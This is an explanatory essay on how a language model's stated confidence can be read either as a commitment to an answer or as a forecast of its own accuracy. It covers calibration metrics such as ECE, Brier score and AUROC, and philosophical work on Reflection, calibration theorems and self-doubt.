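# Verbalized confidence in language models as commitment versus self-prediction

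## What a stated confidence can mean

Verbalized confidence is the certainty a language model states in its output, either in words ("fairly sure") or as a number ("90%"). A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces text by drawing one token after another. It will state a confidence in almost any answer if asked. The stated confidence helps a user decide how much weight to put on the answer, and helps a software system decide when to pass a question to a person. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it is also the only confidence measure available for many widely deployed models, because outsiders cannot read the models' internal probabilities.

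Suppose a user asks who directed *Fight Club*, and a model replies, "David Fincher. I am 90% sure." The second sentence can mean two things.

On the commitment reading, the 90% is a stance on the question itself, which here is about a film. The model puts 0.9 on Fincher and 0.1 on everybody else. It should then act on that view by giving the answer when it has to choose, keeping it when a user only expresses doubt, and dropping it when a user gives a good reason. The stance is faulty if the evidence about the film does not support 0.9, or if the model does not stand behind it. We can check for the second fault by observing what the model does next. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. With probability p of being right, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A model that states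 90% and is trying to maximize its expected score should therefore answer, and abstaining would be inconsistent with its stated confidence.

On the self-prediction reading, the 90% is a forecast of how often the model is right in cases like this one. A single wrong answer does not refute the forecast, since it predicts one error in ten, but a different frequency of correct answers would. To test it, one can collect the answers that the model marked "90%", grade them, and count how many are correct. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match such frequencies. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration similarly, listing it among the training goals that bring a model's descriptions of itself into line with what it does on other inputs.

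### Three cases where the readings diverge

Suppose 70 of the 100 answers a model has given at 90% confidence were right, and it now says "Fincher, 90%". Its stance is 90%, but the best forecast from its record is 70%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition of overconfidence from psychology, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 20 points here. The gap matters in the points game above, where answering has an expected score of +0.5 at a probability of 0.9 and −0.5 at 0.7.

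A model that learned of this record would have a reason to hold its view on Fincher less firmly too, unless it knew something that set this question apart from the other hundred. Models usually don't learn their record, because the evaluator keeps the graded answers. The evaluator can still change every "90" to "70" before users see it, which corrects the number as a forecast but doesn't change what the model will defend or act on.

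The second case needs two quantities named in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022). P(IK), for "I know", is the predicted probability that an answer sampled from the model's own output distribution will be correct. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. Suppose the model answers the *Fight Club* question ten times in separate conversations, naming Fincher six times and other directors four times. An accurate P(IK) is 0.6. If we then show the model one of its "Fincher" answers and ask whether it is correct, it may well say 0.9, since recognising a name is often easier than producing it.

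These numbers do not conflict. If a model assigns 0.9 to Fincher and correctly predicts that 60% of its samples will name him, it should expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of its samples to be correct and name Fincher, and at most 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to be correct and name someone else. Its forecast would fall between 0.54 and 0.58 while its stance stayed at 0.9. Kadavath and colleagues pass on a clearer example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random succeeds about three times in four, so its P(IK) is about 0.75, although we wouldn't say it three-quarters knows the answer. Once it has picked 51, it can factor the number as 3 × 17, and P(True) should rise to nearly 1.

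*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) expresses confidence before and after answering as two conditional probabilities. Let c = 1 stand for a correct answer, x for the prompt, z for the model's reasoning and ŷ for its answer. Confidence before answering estimates P(c = 1 | x), taken over all the responses the model might give. Confidence afterwards estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), for the response it gave. *CALIBER* does not require the two to agree, and treats the gap as information about what the reasoning changed. The two quantities are easy to confuse. For example, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives P(IK) as the original name of P(True).

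P(IK) is a self-prediction by construction. P(True) is closer to a commitment because it is about a particular answer, but whether the model will commit to that answer remains open.

In the third case, a model says that it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has since died, and that it is 90% sure. This confidence makes sense as a stance, and we can test it by checking whether the model gives advice to match and judges similar promises in a similar way. But it has nothing to predict as a forecast, because no answer key exists. A moral realist, who thinks that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, will insist that the model has some error rate, but nobody can measure it.

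Stated confidence could instead be read as a different forecast, such as how often the model agrees with most people. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* why this gives misleading results. The usual definition of calibration assumes that every prediction is either right or wrong. Suppose that on every question in a set, 60 people in 100 give one verdict and 40 give the other, and a model reports 0.6 for the majority verdict each time. The model has described the population perfectly. Graded against the majority, however, it is right every time at a stated 60%, which is an error of 40 points, and it could remove the error only by claiming certainty. The same problem arises outside ethics. Liu and colleagues note that summarization also has no single notion of a correct output.

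### Where the difference lies

Once the model has answered "Fincher", the sentence "my answer is right" is true exactly when Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A model that considered both claims together and gave them different probabilities would be making a mistake. So the two readings of "I am 90% sure" often have the same truth conditions, meaning that the same facts would make the answer right under either reading.

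A confidence stated as a commitment responds to different evidence from one stated as a self-prediction. If the question is about a film, credits and reviews bear on the commitment, while the model's graded record bears on the prediction. A model that commits to an answer also makes itself accountable for it, whereas a model that predicts its own accuracy makes a report that an engineer with the same record could make just as well. Philosophers drew this distinction for people long before language models, when they separated avowing a state of mind from describing it. The two also fail differently. A model may be right nine times in ten when it says "90%" and still abandon every answer at the first objection, so it predicts well but has no commitments. Another may defend all its answers as firmly as 90% confidence deserves but be right only seven times in ten.

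The equivalence holds only when the confidence is about a particular answer. "I get 90% of film questions right" can be true even if "Fincher" is the wrong answer to one of them, and P(IK) is about answers the model has not yet given.

Kumaran draws a similar distinction between confidence as an estimate of correctness and confidence as a disposition to stand behind an answer. This does not exactly match the distinction between commitment and self-prediction, because an estimate that an answer is correct can be either a commitment or a self-prediction. The disposition to stand behind an answer is only the behavioural part of commitment, and a model could have it without good grounds for anything it says.

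A stated confidence may also be neither a commitment nor a self-prediction. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether models have credences, mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence. They find it plausible that models do, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a well-calibrated probability, since a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. Despite this doubt, both readings can still serve as standards, because one can check whether a model's conduct fits its "90%", and whether its record does, without deciding whether it has beliefs.

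### Which cases count as "like this one"

A self-prediction depends on its reference class, the group of cases used to calculate the success rate. Suppose evaluators have graded 1,000 of the model's earlier answers and found 700 right. These include 200 answers about films, of which 180 were right, and 50 answers given without prior reasoning, of which 30 were right. The *Fight Club* answer is about a film and was given without reasoning, so the forecast could be 70%, 90% or 60%. All three figures are accurate for their class. The record may contain only two film answers given without reasoning, or none, so combining the two narrower classes may not give a usable forecast.

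Narrowing the class further does not help, because a class containing one answer to one question has a success rate of either 0 or 1. P(IK) avoids this by taking repeated draws on a single question as its class. This gives it a definite value, but the value depends on how the draws are made. A calibration test instead groups answers by the model's stated confidence. Brom (2026) writes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration measures how often answers given at some confidence are right and "says nothing about any single answer". It may not describe sub-groups of those answers either. If a model gives 90% confidence on 100 film questions and gets them all right, then gives 90% confidence on 100 chemistry questions and gets 80 right, it is perfectly calibrated at 90% overall but off by ten points in each subject.

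The stance does not avoid this difficulty entirely, because a model answering the film question still has to determine which past experience is relevant. But "I am right 90% of the time" is incomplete without specifying which questions it covers, a detail that "Fincher, 90%" does not need.

### Getting a number out of a model

Keeling and Street sort the methods for attributing confidence to a model into three groups and illustrate them with the *Fight Club* question. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) include one for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and another for a number between 0 and 10, while Kumaran uses both a 0–100 scale and a ten-step scale with labels. In each case the model samples its reply from a probability distribution, so a stated "90%" is one of several numbers it might have given, and asking a hundred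 times shows how much they vary.

Another method is to ask the question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, its inferred confidence is about 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its inferred confidence in Fincher is about 40%. But a model can repeat the same mistake 95 times, so finding the success rate that P(IK) predicts requires grading the answers.

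The remaining method uses the network's output probabilities. One version prompts the model with "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" and takes the probability of the token "True". The other takes the probability of the answer's own tokens and is called log-probability confidence, because software stores the logarithms of these probabilities to avoid very small products. A fifty-word answer whose words each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.000014, which is little evidence of whether the answer is correct. The network also assigns these probabilities to wordings, so "Fincher" and "David Fincher" split the probability of what is the same answer.

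Sampling and token probabilities both depend on temperature, the number by which the network's raw scores are divided before they are converted to probabilities. If "True" has probability 0.75 at temperature 1, its odds against "False" are 3 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared to 9 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.90. At temperature 2 the odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.63. The film and the network's weights are the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1, the usual training value, as the least arbitrary choice, but they still see no established mechanism by which a model's credences, if it has any, would show up in the spread of its answers.

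### Scoring the number

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the frequency of correct answers. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The result depends on the bin edges, as Brom notes, and does not show whether the model is over- or underconfident.

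The Brier score is the mean of (r − c)², where r is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so an honest report gets the best score on average. If the true chance of being right is p, a report of r has an expected score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on r, and it is zero only when r = p.

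AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it doesn't measure calibration.

The table shows how much these measures can differ across four ways of reporting confidence in the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right. For the "by difficulty" row, the model gets 45 of 50 easy questions and 25 of 50 hard questions right.

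| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| By difficulty: 90% if easy, 50% if hard | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The model that always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues also warn about this failure of ECE. The model that always gives 90% gets the same Brier score as if it had always given 50%. In the bottom row, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would still be 90% confident in 30 wrong answers.

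The numbers in the difficulty row depend only on the question, so the model could have produced them before answering. They are still perfectly calibrated and have a respectable AUROC, so a good result on both measures does not show that a model has assessed the answer it gave. All three measures are calculated from the stated confidence and an answer key, without regard to what the model does afterwards. A model could therefore score well on all of them while refusing every bet that would be worth taking at its stated confidence.

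## Philosophical arguments about avowing a probability and describing oneself

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen likened stating a subjective probability, or one's own degree of belief, to expressing an intention. A woman who says she intends to repay you on Friday tells you something about herself, but she also takes on a commitment that she can fail to live up to. Van Fraassen denied that she is giving an autobiographical report when she says that rain seems 80% likely to her. If she were, her statement would be true whenever she was in that state of mind, whether or not it rained, just as "I have a headache" is true whenever she has one.

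A promise shows the difference between committing oneself and describing oneself. Suppose a man promises you a horse, and you ask whether you will really get one. He answers that he was only reporting how he felt when he made the promise, and that he keeps about half his promises. Both statements may be true, and the second would be useful to you, but if he says nothing more, he has withdrawn the promise.

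Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, use "voluntarism" for van Fraassen's view that someone who states a subjective probability makes a commitment, and "descriptivism" for the view that she merely describes herself. Voluntarism amounts to the commitment reading applied to people. Descriptivism is close to the self-prediction reading, but describing one's state of mind is different from forecasting one's success. If a model's degree of belief in the answer "Fincher" is 0.9, "I am 90% sure" describes the model accurately even if only 70% of its answers at that confidence are right. As a forecast, the statement would be 20 points too high.

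The same words can express a commitment or describe the speaker. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, writes a stated opinion as P(A) = x, where A may itself mention the speaker's opinions. The whole formula expresses an attitude, while an opinion mentioned inside the brackets is only a fact about the speaker. "I am 90% sure it was Fincher" can therefore express a commitment, but in "if I am 90% sure, I am usually right", the first clause only mentions a state the speaker may be in. "Yesterday I was 90% sure" is also just a report, and doesn't commit the speaker to anything about the film today.

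### Reflection

A promise limits what you can sensibly say about your future conduct. Van Fraassen argued that a stated probability similarly limits what you can say about your future opinions, and he called the constraint Reflection:

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

Here q is any claim, P₀ stands for your opinions now, P₁ for your opinions at some later time, and the vertical bar means "given that". If you suppose that tomorrow you will be 80% sure of rain, on that supposition you should be 80% sure of it today.

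In 1984 van Fraassen supported Reflection with a diachronic Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that you consider fair individually but that together lose you money whatever happens. It is diachronic if you take the bets at different times. Van Fraassen's later paper has a version for children, in which a boy called Pierino values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He is therefore willing to trade three marbles for one block now and nine blocks for three marbles next year, which leaves him with eight fewer blocks and the same number of marbles.

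The best-known objection to Reflection uses the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would give him opinions he didn't want to act on. Suppose he expects to be certain, once he hears the song, that it is safe to steer towards it. Reflection would require him to be certain of that now, but the sensible response is to have the crew tie him to the mast. Ordinary forgetting raises a similar objection. You may be sure what you had for breakfast and also sure that you won't remember it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it today.

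By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on Dutch books, because they depend on a model of decision-making that may be too simple. He argued instead from the example of a professional forecaster, Piero, who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. If every set of data that could arrive overnight would, by Piero's own procedures, bring that figure below 20% by morning, his forecasting is defective even if nobody bets on it. The evening figure should be the best available estimate of the morning one. Van Fraassen's revised principle is that your current opinion must lie within the range of opinions you may later hold, as far as you can now tell. It also covers people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers.

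Piero's case is persuasive because by morning he will have more data and be just as skilled. Ulysses expects to lose his judgement, so the analogy does little to show that he should defer to his later self. Green and Hitchcock think that Reflection, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than its critics suppose. But they also argue that descriptivism can make sense of it, while voluntarism is not especially well suited to do so. A descriptivist might argue that if my later self will know more and reason as well as I do, I should trust her as I would any better-informed forecaster. So someone can accept Reflection without accepting that stating a probability is a commitment.

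### The forecaster who comments on her own record

Van Fraassen gave another argument in 1984 that bears more directly on the two readings. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated about rain. On 100 days she announces a probability of 0.8, and it rains on 80 of them. She then adds, "When I say 0.8, it rains 70% of the time." This is another judgment about the same 100 days, and it is off by ten points. If it had rained on 70 of the days, her comment would have been accurate, but her forecasts would have been off by ten points. The comment and the forecasts can't both be right, whatever the weather, so adding the comment guarantees that her judgments as a whole are miscalibrated.

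This matters because a coherent set of opinions, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability, can turn out to be calibrated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, van Fraassen showed in 1983 that coherence is logically equivalent to potential calibration. The forecaster's opinions therefore cannot be calibrated, whatever the weather turns out to be.

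The argument does not show which of the two judgments she should give up. If a colleague's careful record shows that it rains on 70% of these days, she would do better to stop saying 0.8. The colleague can say, "When she announces 0.8, it rains 70% of the time", without conflict, because the 0.8 was not the colleague's opinion.

Moore's paradox involves a similar asymmetry. It is absurd to say "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but I don't believe he did," although both halves could be true together. It is sensible to say "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but she doesn't believe he did." A voluntarist can easily explain the absurdity, because the speaker takes a position and disowns it in the same sentence. A descriptivist must also assume that the speaker knows what she believes. On that assumption, if she sincerely asserts that Fincher directed the film, she believes it and knows that she does,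 which contradicts the second half of her sentence.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), asked what a coherent forecaster should expect of his own record. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then learns whether it rained. A tester selects some of the days, such as every day for which the forecast was roughly 30%, or every day that followed a wet one. The tester can use any rule that decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known. Dawid compared the proportion of test days on which it rains with the average forecast for those days. He proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the difference will shrink to zero as the number of test days grows without limit.

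In the proof, rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, so a coherent forecast is the forecaster's expected value for the outcome, given everything he knows that day. His expected error on each new forecast is therefore zero, however large his earlier errors were, and he expects the errors to cancel out over a long enough run.

One of Dawid's examples shows how such a forecaster learns. He treats rain as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias and starts by considering every bias equally likely. After r wet days out of n, his forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so seven wet days in ten would give 8/12, or about 67%. If the proportion of wet days settles at 70%, so will his forecasts, and they will be calibrated. They can still fail a more demanding test, such as calibration on only the days after rain. If wet days tend to follow wet days, it will rain on more than 70% of those days, but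 he will still forecast 70%.

The theorem has the awkward consequence that a coherent forecaster must attribute a bad record to bad luck, because each forecast already took account of all the earlier outcomes. Suppose he has made 100 forecasts at 90%, and only 70 came true. He has to call this bad luck even though his own forecasts implied that the chance of 70 or fewer was about one in 40 million. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent."

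Dawid wrote that the result had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally. In his view, a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as those of an external statistical system, and should modify or replace them when they clearly fail, even though this is incoherent. He doubted, but did not rule out, that a coherent forecaster could avoid the conflict by taking his own calibration into account as he went along. Oakes (1985) proved that no such forecaster exists.

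Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, was less troubled. He regards coherence as a very mild requirement, because someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, though he will soon be wrong. Kadane also points out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has settled in advance how he would respond to every possible future observation and discovery, which no human can do. A real forecaster therefore has no complete plan to abandon when he changes his methods after a bad year.

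Dawid's result is a reason to expect the commitment and self-prediction readings to agree, since a coherent forecaster expects the probabilities he avows to be accurate forecasts of his own success, though he may be badly wrong. The result also depends on the forecaster learning the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider an assessor who doesn't learn them. If she regards a set of events as interchangeable, she expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent.

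Suppose a woman answers 100 questions about rivers from a single almanac. She is 80% sure that the almanac is genuine and all her answers are right; otherwise it is a hoax and they are all wrong. She should be 80% confident in every answer, yet she is certain that her score will be either 100 or 0. If someone graded each answer before she gave the next, she would learn from the first grade whether the almanac was genuine, and she could be certain, and calibrated, from then on. A language model in use usually gets no such grades, and its errors are probably connected, because many answers can depend on the same faulty text in its training data. Even a perfectly coherent model would therefore have no general reason to expect its stated confidence to match its success rate.

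### When the two readings must agree

For a single answer, the link between the readings is much tighter. Take an agent that is coherent and knows exactly what its own degrees of belief are, and suppose it gives q a probability of 0.9. It is already certain of this fact about itself, so supposing that the fact is true changes nothing:

P(q | P(q) = 0.9) = P(q) = 0.9

This is Reflection applied to the present self instead of a later one, and the philosopher David Christensen calls it Self-Respect. An agent of this kind cannot be 90% sure of "Fincher" and also think its answer has only a 70% chance of being right, because the answer is right exactly when Fincher directed the film.

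The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* shows that such an agent cannot admit to even a modest fault. Suppose the agent is more than 99% sure of q and knows that it is. Suppose it also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is badly wrong about q, meaning that it is nearly certain of q when q is false or nearly rules q out when q is true. Since it knows it is nearly certain of q, only the first mistake is possible, so it must give more than 5% to q being false. It is then less than 95% sure of q, which contradicts the assumption that it is more than 99% sure.

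So a stance on an answer and a prediction about that same answer can differ only if the agent is incoherent, or is unsure of its own degrees of belief or of their reliability. Any of these could easily be true of a language model. Asked in separate conversations, it might give 0.8 to "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and 0.4 to "someone other than Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which add up to 1.2 rather than 1. It also samples the number it states, and it has usually never seen a record of how its answers were graded.

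People may also know their own degrees of belief imperfectly, and this need not make them irrational. Roush argues in *Second Guessing* (2009) that which degrees of belief a person has is an empirical matter, and that rationality no more requires knowing them perfectly than knowing how many people have swine flu.

Self-doubt is hard to explain without such an allowance. Christensen describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should surely become less confident and check her work. Andy Egan and Adam Elga showed that a coherent agent with good knowledge of its own beliefs can't consider itself an "anti-expert". They recommend that the doctor lower her confidence without concluding that her present judgment is unreliable. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this advice leaves her with no reason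 to lower it.

### Correcting a stance with a record

The doctor's lack of sleep doesn't affect what the test results indicate, and a well-rested colleague who had reached the same diagnosis from the same results could ignore it. Christensen calls this kind of evidence agent-specific. A model's graded record is also agent-specific, because it may give the model a reason to doubt its answer "Fincher" without giving one to a critic who has just watched the credits.

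Roger White suggested one way of using this evidence in "On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers" (2009). You should trust a thermometer's reading only as far as you think the thermometer is reliable, and perhaps you should treat your own conclusions the same way. If you conclude that q, your confidence in q should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself on this question before thinking about it. Sliwa and Horowitz, in "Respecting All The Evidence" (2015), call this rule Guess Calibration and note that White does not go as far as defending it.

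Roush's rule also takes account of how confident you were to begin with. She represents reliability as a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that q is true when you believe it to a given degree. Writing P for your own probabilities and PR for objective ones, her rule, called Cal, is:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Suppose you believe q to degree x, and claims like q are true with probability y when you believe them to that degree. On that supposition, your confidence in q should be y. Roush derives this from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which your confidence in something should equal its objective chance if you know that chance.

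We can apply Cal to the model from the previous section, which gave 100 answers at 90% confidence and got 70 right. Let q be "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", let x be 0.9, and estimate y as 0.7. When the model learns its record, Cal requires it to lower its confidence in q from 0.9 to 0.7, which raises its probability that somebody else directed the film from 0.1 to 0.3. The model should now abstain in that section's points game, whereas an evaluator's relabelling would not have changed its behaviour.

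The rule can raise confidence as well as lower it. If 97 of the 100 answers had been right, the model should move up to 0.97. The evidence about the film still matters, because it determines the model's initial confidence and therefore which point on the curve applies. The point matters because a model could be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6.

The model may also doubt whether the record applies to this question. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to such cases by averaging over the possibilities. If the model thinks there is a 50% chance that its initial 0.9 is accurate here and a 50% chance that the 70% record applies, its new confidence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

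Roush argues that these corrections do not go on forever. After a model moves from 0.9 to 0.7, any second correction should be based on how often it is right when it begins at 0.9 and corrects itself to 0.7, not on how often it is right when it begins at 0.7. Cases of the first kind are much rarer. Each further correction needs a narrower set of cases, so the evidence soon runs out, and the model should then stop correcting.

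The same formula applies to other people's confidence. Roush imagines learning that Alice is 90% sure of something, while believing that such claims are true only half the time when Alice is that sure. If you know nothing else about the matter, your own confidence should be 50%. A user can discount a model's "90%" in the same way. The user doesn't have to change the model's confidence, but a model that learns its own record has to revise its view of the film or remain inconsistent.

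Roush holds that an agent can coherently be 90% sure of q while being confident that its 90% judgments are right only 70% of the time. Such an agent violates the Principal Principle, but the laws of probability alone do not forbid this. Suppose, however, that the agent already accepts Cal, so that its confidence in q given the bad record is 0.7, and that it is 99% sure of the record and of its own initial confidence. By the laws of probability, its confidence in q can then be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.703. An agent that accepts Cal can therefore remain more confident in q than its record supports only until it has taken into account that record and its own initial confidence.

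Cal also conflicts with Dawid's result. Dawid's forecaster is certain from the start that he will be calibrated in the long run, so he cannot coherently learn from a bad record. Roush's agent can learn from one because it gives some probability in advance to its judgments being unreliable. Roush's agent seems the better model for a person or a language model, since neither has grounds for the forecaster's certainty.

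### Two doctors with the same evidence

Sliwa and Horowitz test White's rule on a medical case. Anton, an anaesthesiologist, has to choose between dose A and dose B. He studies the evidence, which strongly supports B, and becomes highly confident in B. Then the hospital's chef confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's breakfast and tells him that doctors in this condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact ordinary porcini, but Anton cannot know this. Under White's rule, he should lower his confidence in B to 0.6.

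Anton's colleague Anna studies the same evidence, misjudges it and concludes that A is the right dose. She then hears the same story from the chef and becomes 60% confident of A. By White's rule, she is just as rational as Anton, who read the evidence correctly. The problem remains even without the mushrooms. If the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but someone with an excellent record makes a rare mistake and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false, her conclusion is still rational by White's rule.

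Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose Evidential Calibration. When your evidence favours a claim, your confidence in that claim should equal the expected reliability of your best guess. The evidence favours B, so both doctors should be 60% confident of B, which makes Anton's confidence right and Anna's wrong.

Anna cannot follow this rule because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she has already misjudged which dose the evidence favours, and she can't learn this from the chef's statistic. She can apply Cal because it starts from her own confidence, but for the same reason it doesn't correct her choice of dose. (Roush proposed Cal and also wrote the encyclopedia entry, which favours it.) Evidential Calibration can usefully be treated as a standard for an outside judge who knows what the evidence supports, and Cal as a procedure for an agent that has only its own judgment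 and its record. A model that misreads a source can follow Cal correctly and still not meet the standard of Evidential Calibration.

### Letting the two levels differ

Some philosophers think that Anton need not reconcile his opinions. On this view, known as level-splitting, he should remain highly confident of dose B, because the medical evidence supports that, but be only 60% confident that his evidence supports B, because the chef's testimony supports that level of confidence. Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson argue that a norm still applies to you even if you have evidence that you failed to follow it. The two opinions are also about different subjects, doses and Anton's reasoning. We accept similar combinations in ethics, where a person may be obliged to do something while having good reason to believe that she isn't.

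Sliwa and Horowitz reply by asking what Anton would do next. He might say that he is probably irrational to be so confident of B, but that B is the right dose, so someone should fetch the syringe. Treating a patient this way would be reckless, even if he said it with regret.

In their other objection, Anton works out doses for 20 people and remains highly confident each time. Looking back, he is confident that he got them all right. If he were only 60% reliable, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about one in 27,000. He can therefore conclude that the mushrooms never affected him, although nobody has checked any of the doses. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is not a good way to find out whether you are reliable. Evidential Calibration blocks this reasoning, because Anton would be 60% confident of each dose and would expect to have got about 12 right.

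Level-splitting supports only a limited gap between the two readings. Its defenders allow Anton to be confident of B while doubting his reasoning. That doesn't allow him to give different probabilities to "B is the right dose" and "my answer, B, is right", which are true in exactly the same circumstances. Similarly, level-splitting doesn't justify a language model giving 0.95 to "Fincher" and 0.6 to "my answer is correct" in the same context. At most, it would justify high confidence in "Fincher" combined with doubt about whether the model had good grounds for that answer.

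### Rational agents who are miscalibrated

Kevin Dorst argues in "Being Rational and Being Wrong" (2023) that we should often expect rational people to be miscalibrated. Psychologists often find that people's opinions held at 80% confidence are true perhaps 60% of the time, and conclude that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst thinks this inference is often unsound because it assumes too close a connection between being rational and being right. He proposes working out how far a rational person would deviate from calibration on the particular test, and comparing people's results with that prediction.

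The almanac reader is rational but sure to be miscalibrated. The choice of questions can also make a rational agent miscalibrated. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. A test-maker who wants a difficult exam keeps all 200 questions that the agent got wrong and 200 that it got right. On this exam, the agent is right 50% of the time at a stated 80%, which looks like serious overconfidence even though none of its judgments were faulty. Builders of language model benchmarks often select questions that earlier models got wrong, which probably has a weaker version of the same effect on any new model that shares those models' mistakes.

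Dorst's argument works better as a defense of the stance than of the forecast. If "80%" was a prediction about this exam, it was wrong by 30 points, however well the agent reasoned about each question. If it was a stance on each question, the exam result alone doesn't show that the stance was unjustified. Once the agent learns how the test-maker chose the questions, it should lower its confidence on that exam, much as Anton should after hearing from the chef.

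### Whether language models have credences

All these arguments assume an agent with degrees of belief, or credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They argue that scientists who write that a model is 80% confident should generally be taken literally, as trying to describe a fact about the model. They also conclude that, even if models do have credences, most of these published claims could be false, because asking the model, sampling its answers and reading its output probabilities may all fail to track them.

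In "Are Language Models Rational?" (2024), Hofweber, Hase and colleagues connect belief with assent. On their account, a model's credence in a claim, meaning how strongly it believes the claim, depends on the probabilities it assigns to its next tokens when it can assent to the claim or deny it. They conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

If they are right, a model can be mistaken about its own confidence. Suppose a model has a 0.75 probability of assenting when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but writes "I am 90% sure." As a description of its credence, the sentence is off by 15 percentage points. This kind of imperfect self-knowledge allows the two readings to differ. But the account also faces a problem from the previous section. The probability of assent changes with the temperature, and it is odd to think that an engineer could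 make a model believe something more firmly by adjusting a sampling setting.

Moore's paradox suggests a different test. A model that treats its statements as stances should reject "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but I don't believe he did", but accept the same sentence about another model's beliefs. It should also refuse to say "Fincher, 90%, but this answer is probably wrong". Passing would be weak evidence, because a model can learn which sentences sound absurd from the many philosophical texts on Moore's paradox. The evidence would be stronger if the model also acted on the confidence it states, which experimenters can check separately.

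### Whether a language model can assert anything

Voluntarism raises a further problem, because a commitment seems to need someone who can be held to it. If the man who promised you a horse doesn't deliver, you can complain, demand compensation or stop believing him, and he has reason to care. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn similarly argue in "AI Assertion" that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. One trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

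Developers can retrain a model that makes false claims, and users can stop relying on it, but whether this amounts to a sanction is debatable. A person who loses her reputation for honesty usually knows it and can change her behavior to win it back. A model that gives a user a false answer typically starts the next conversation with no trace of the complaint, although a system with lasting memory and a persistent track record would be closer to the human case.

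In "Chatting with Bots" (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne see strong reasons both for and against the claim that chatbots make assertions. They propose a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions". The idea comes from child development, where young children seem to tell us things before they are fully answerable for what they say. On this view, a stated "90%" could be a partial commitment, which we may criticise and correct without blaming the model as we would an adult.

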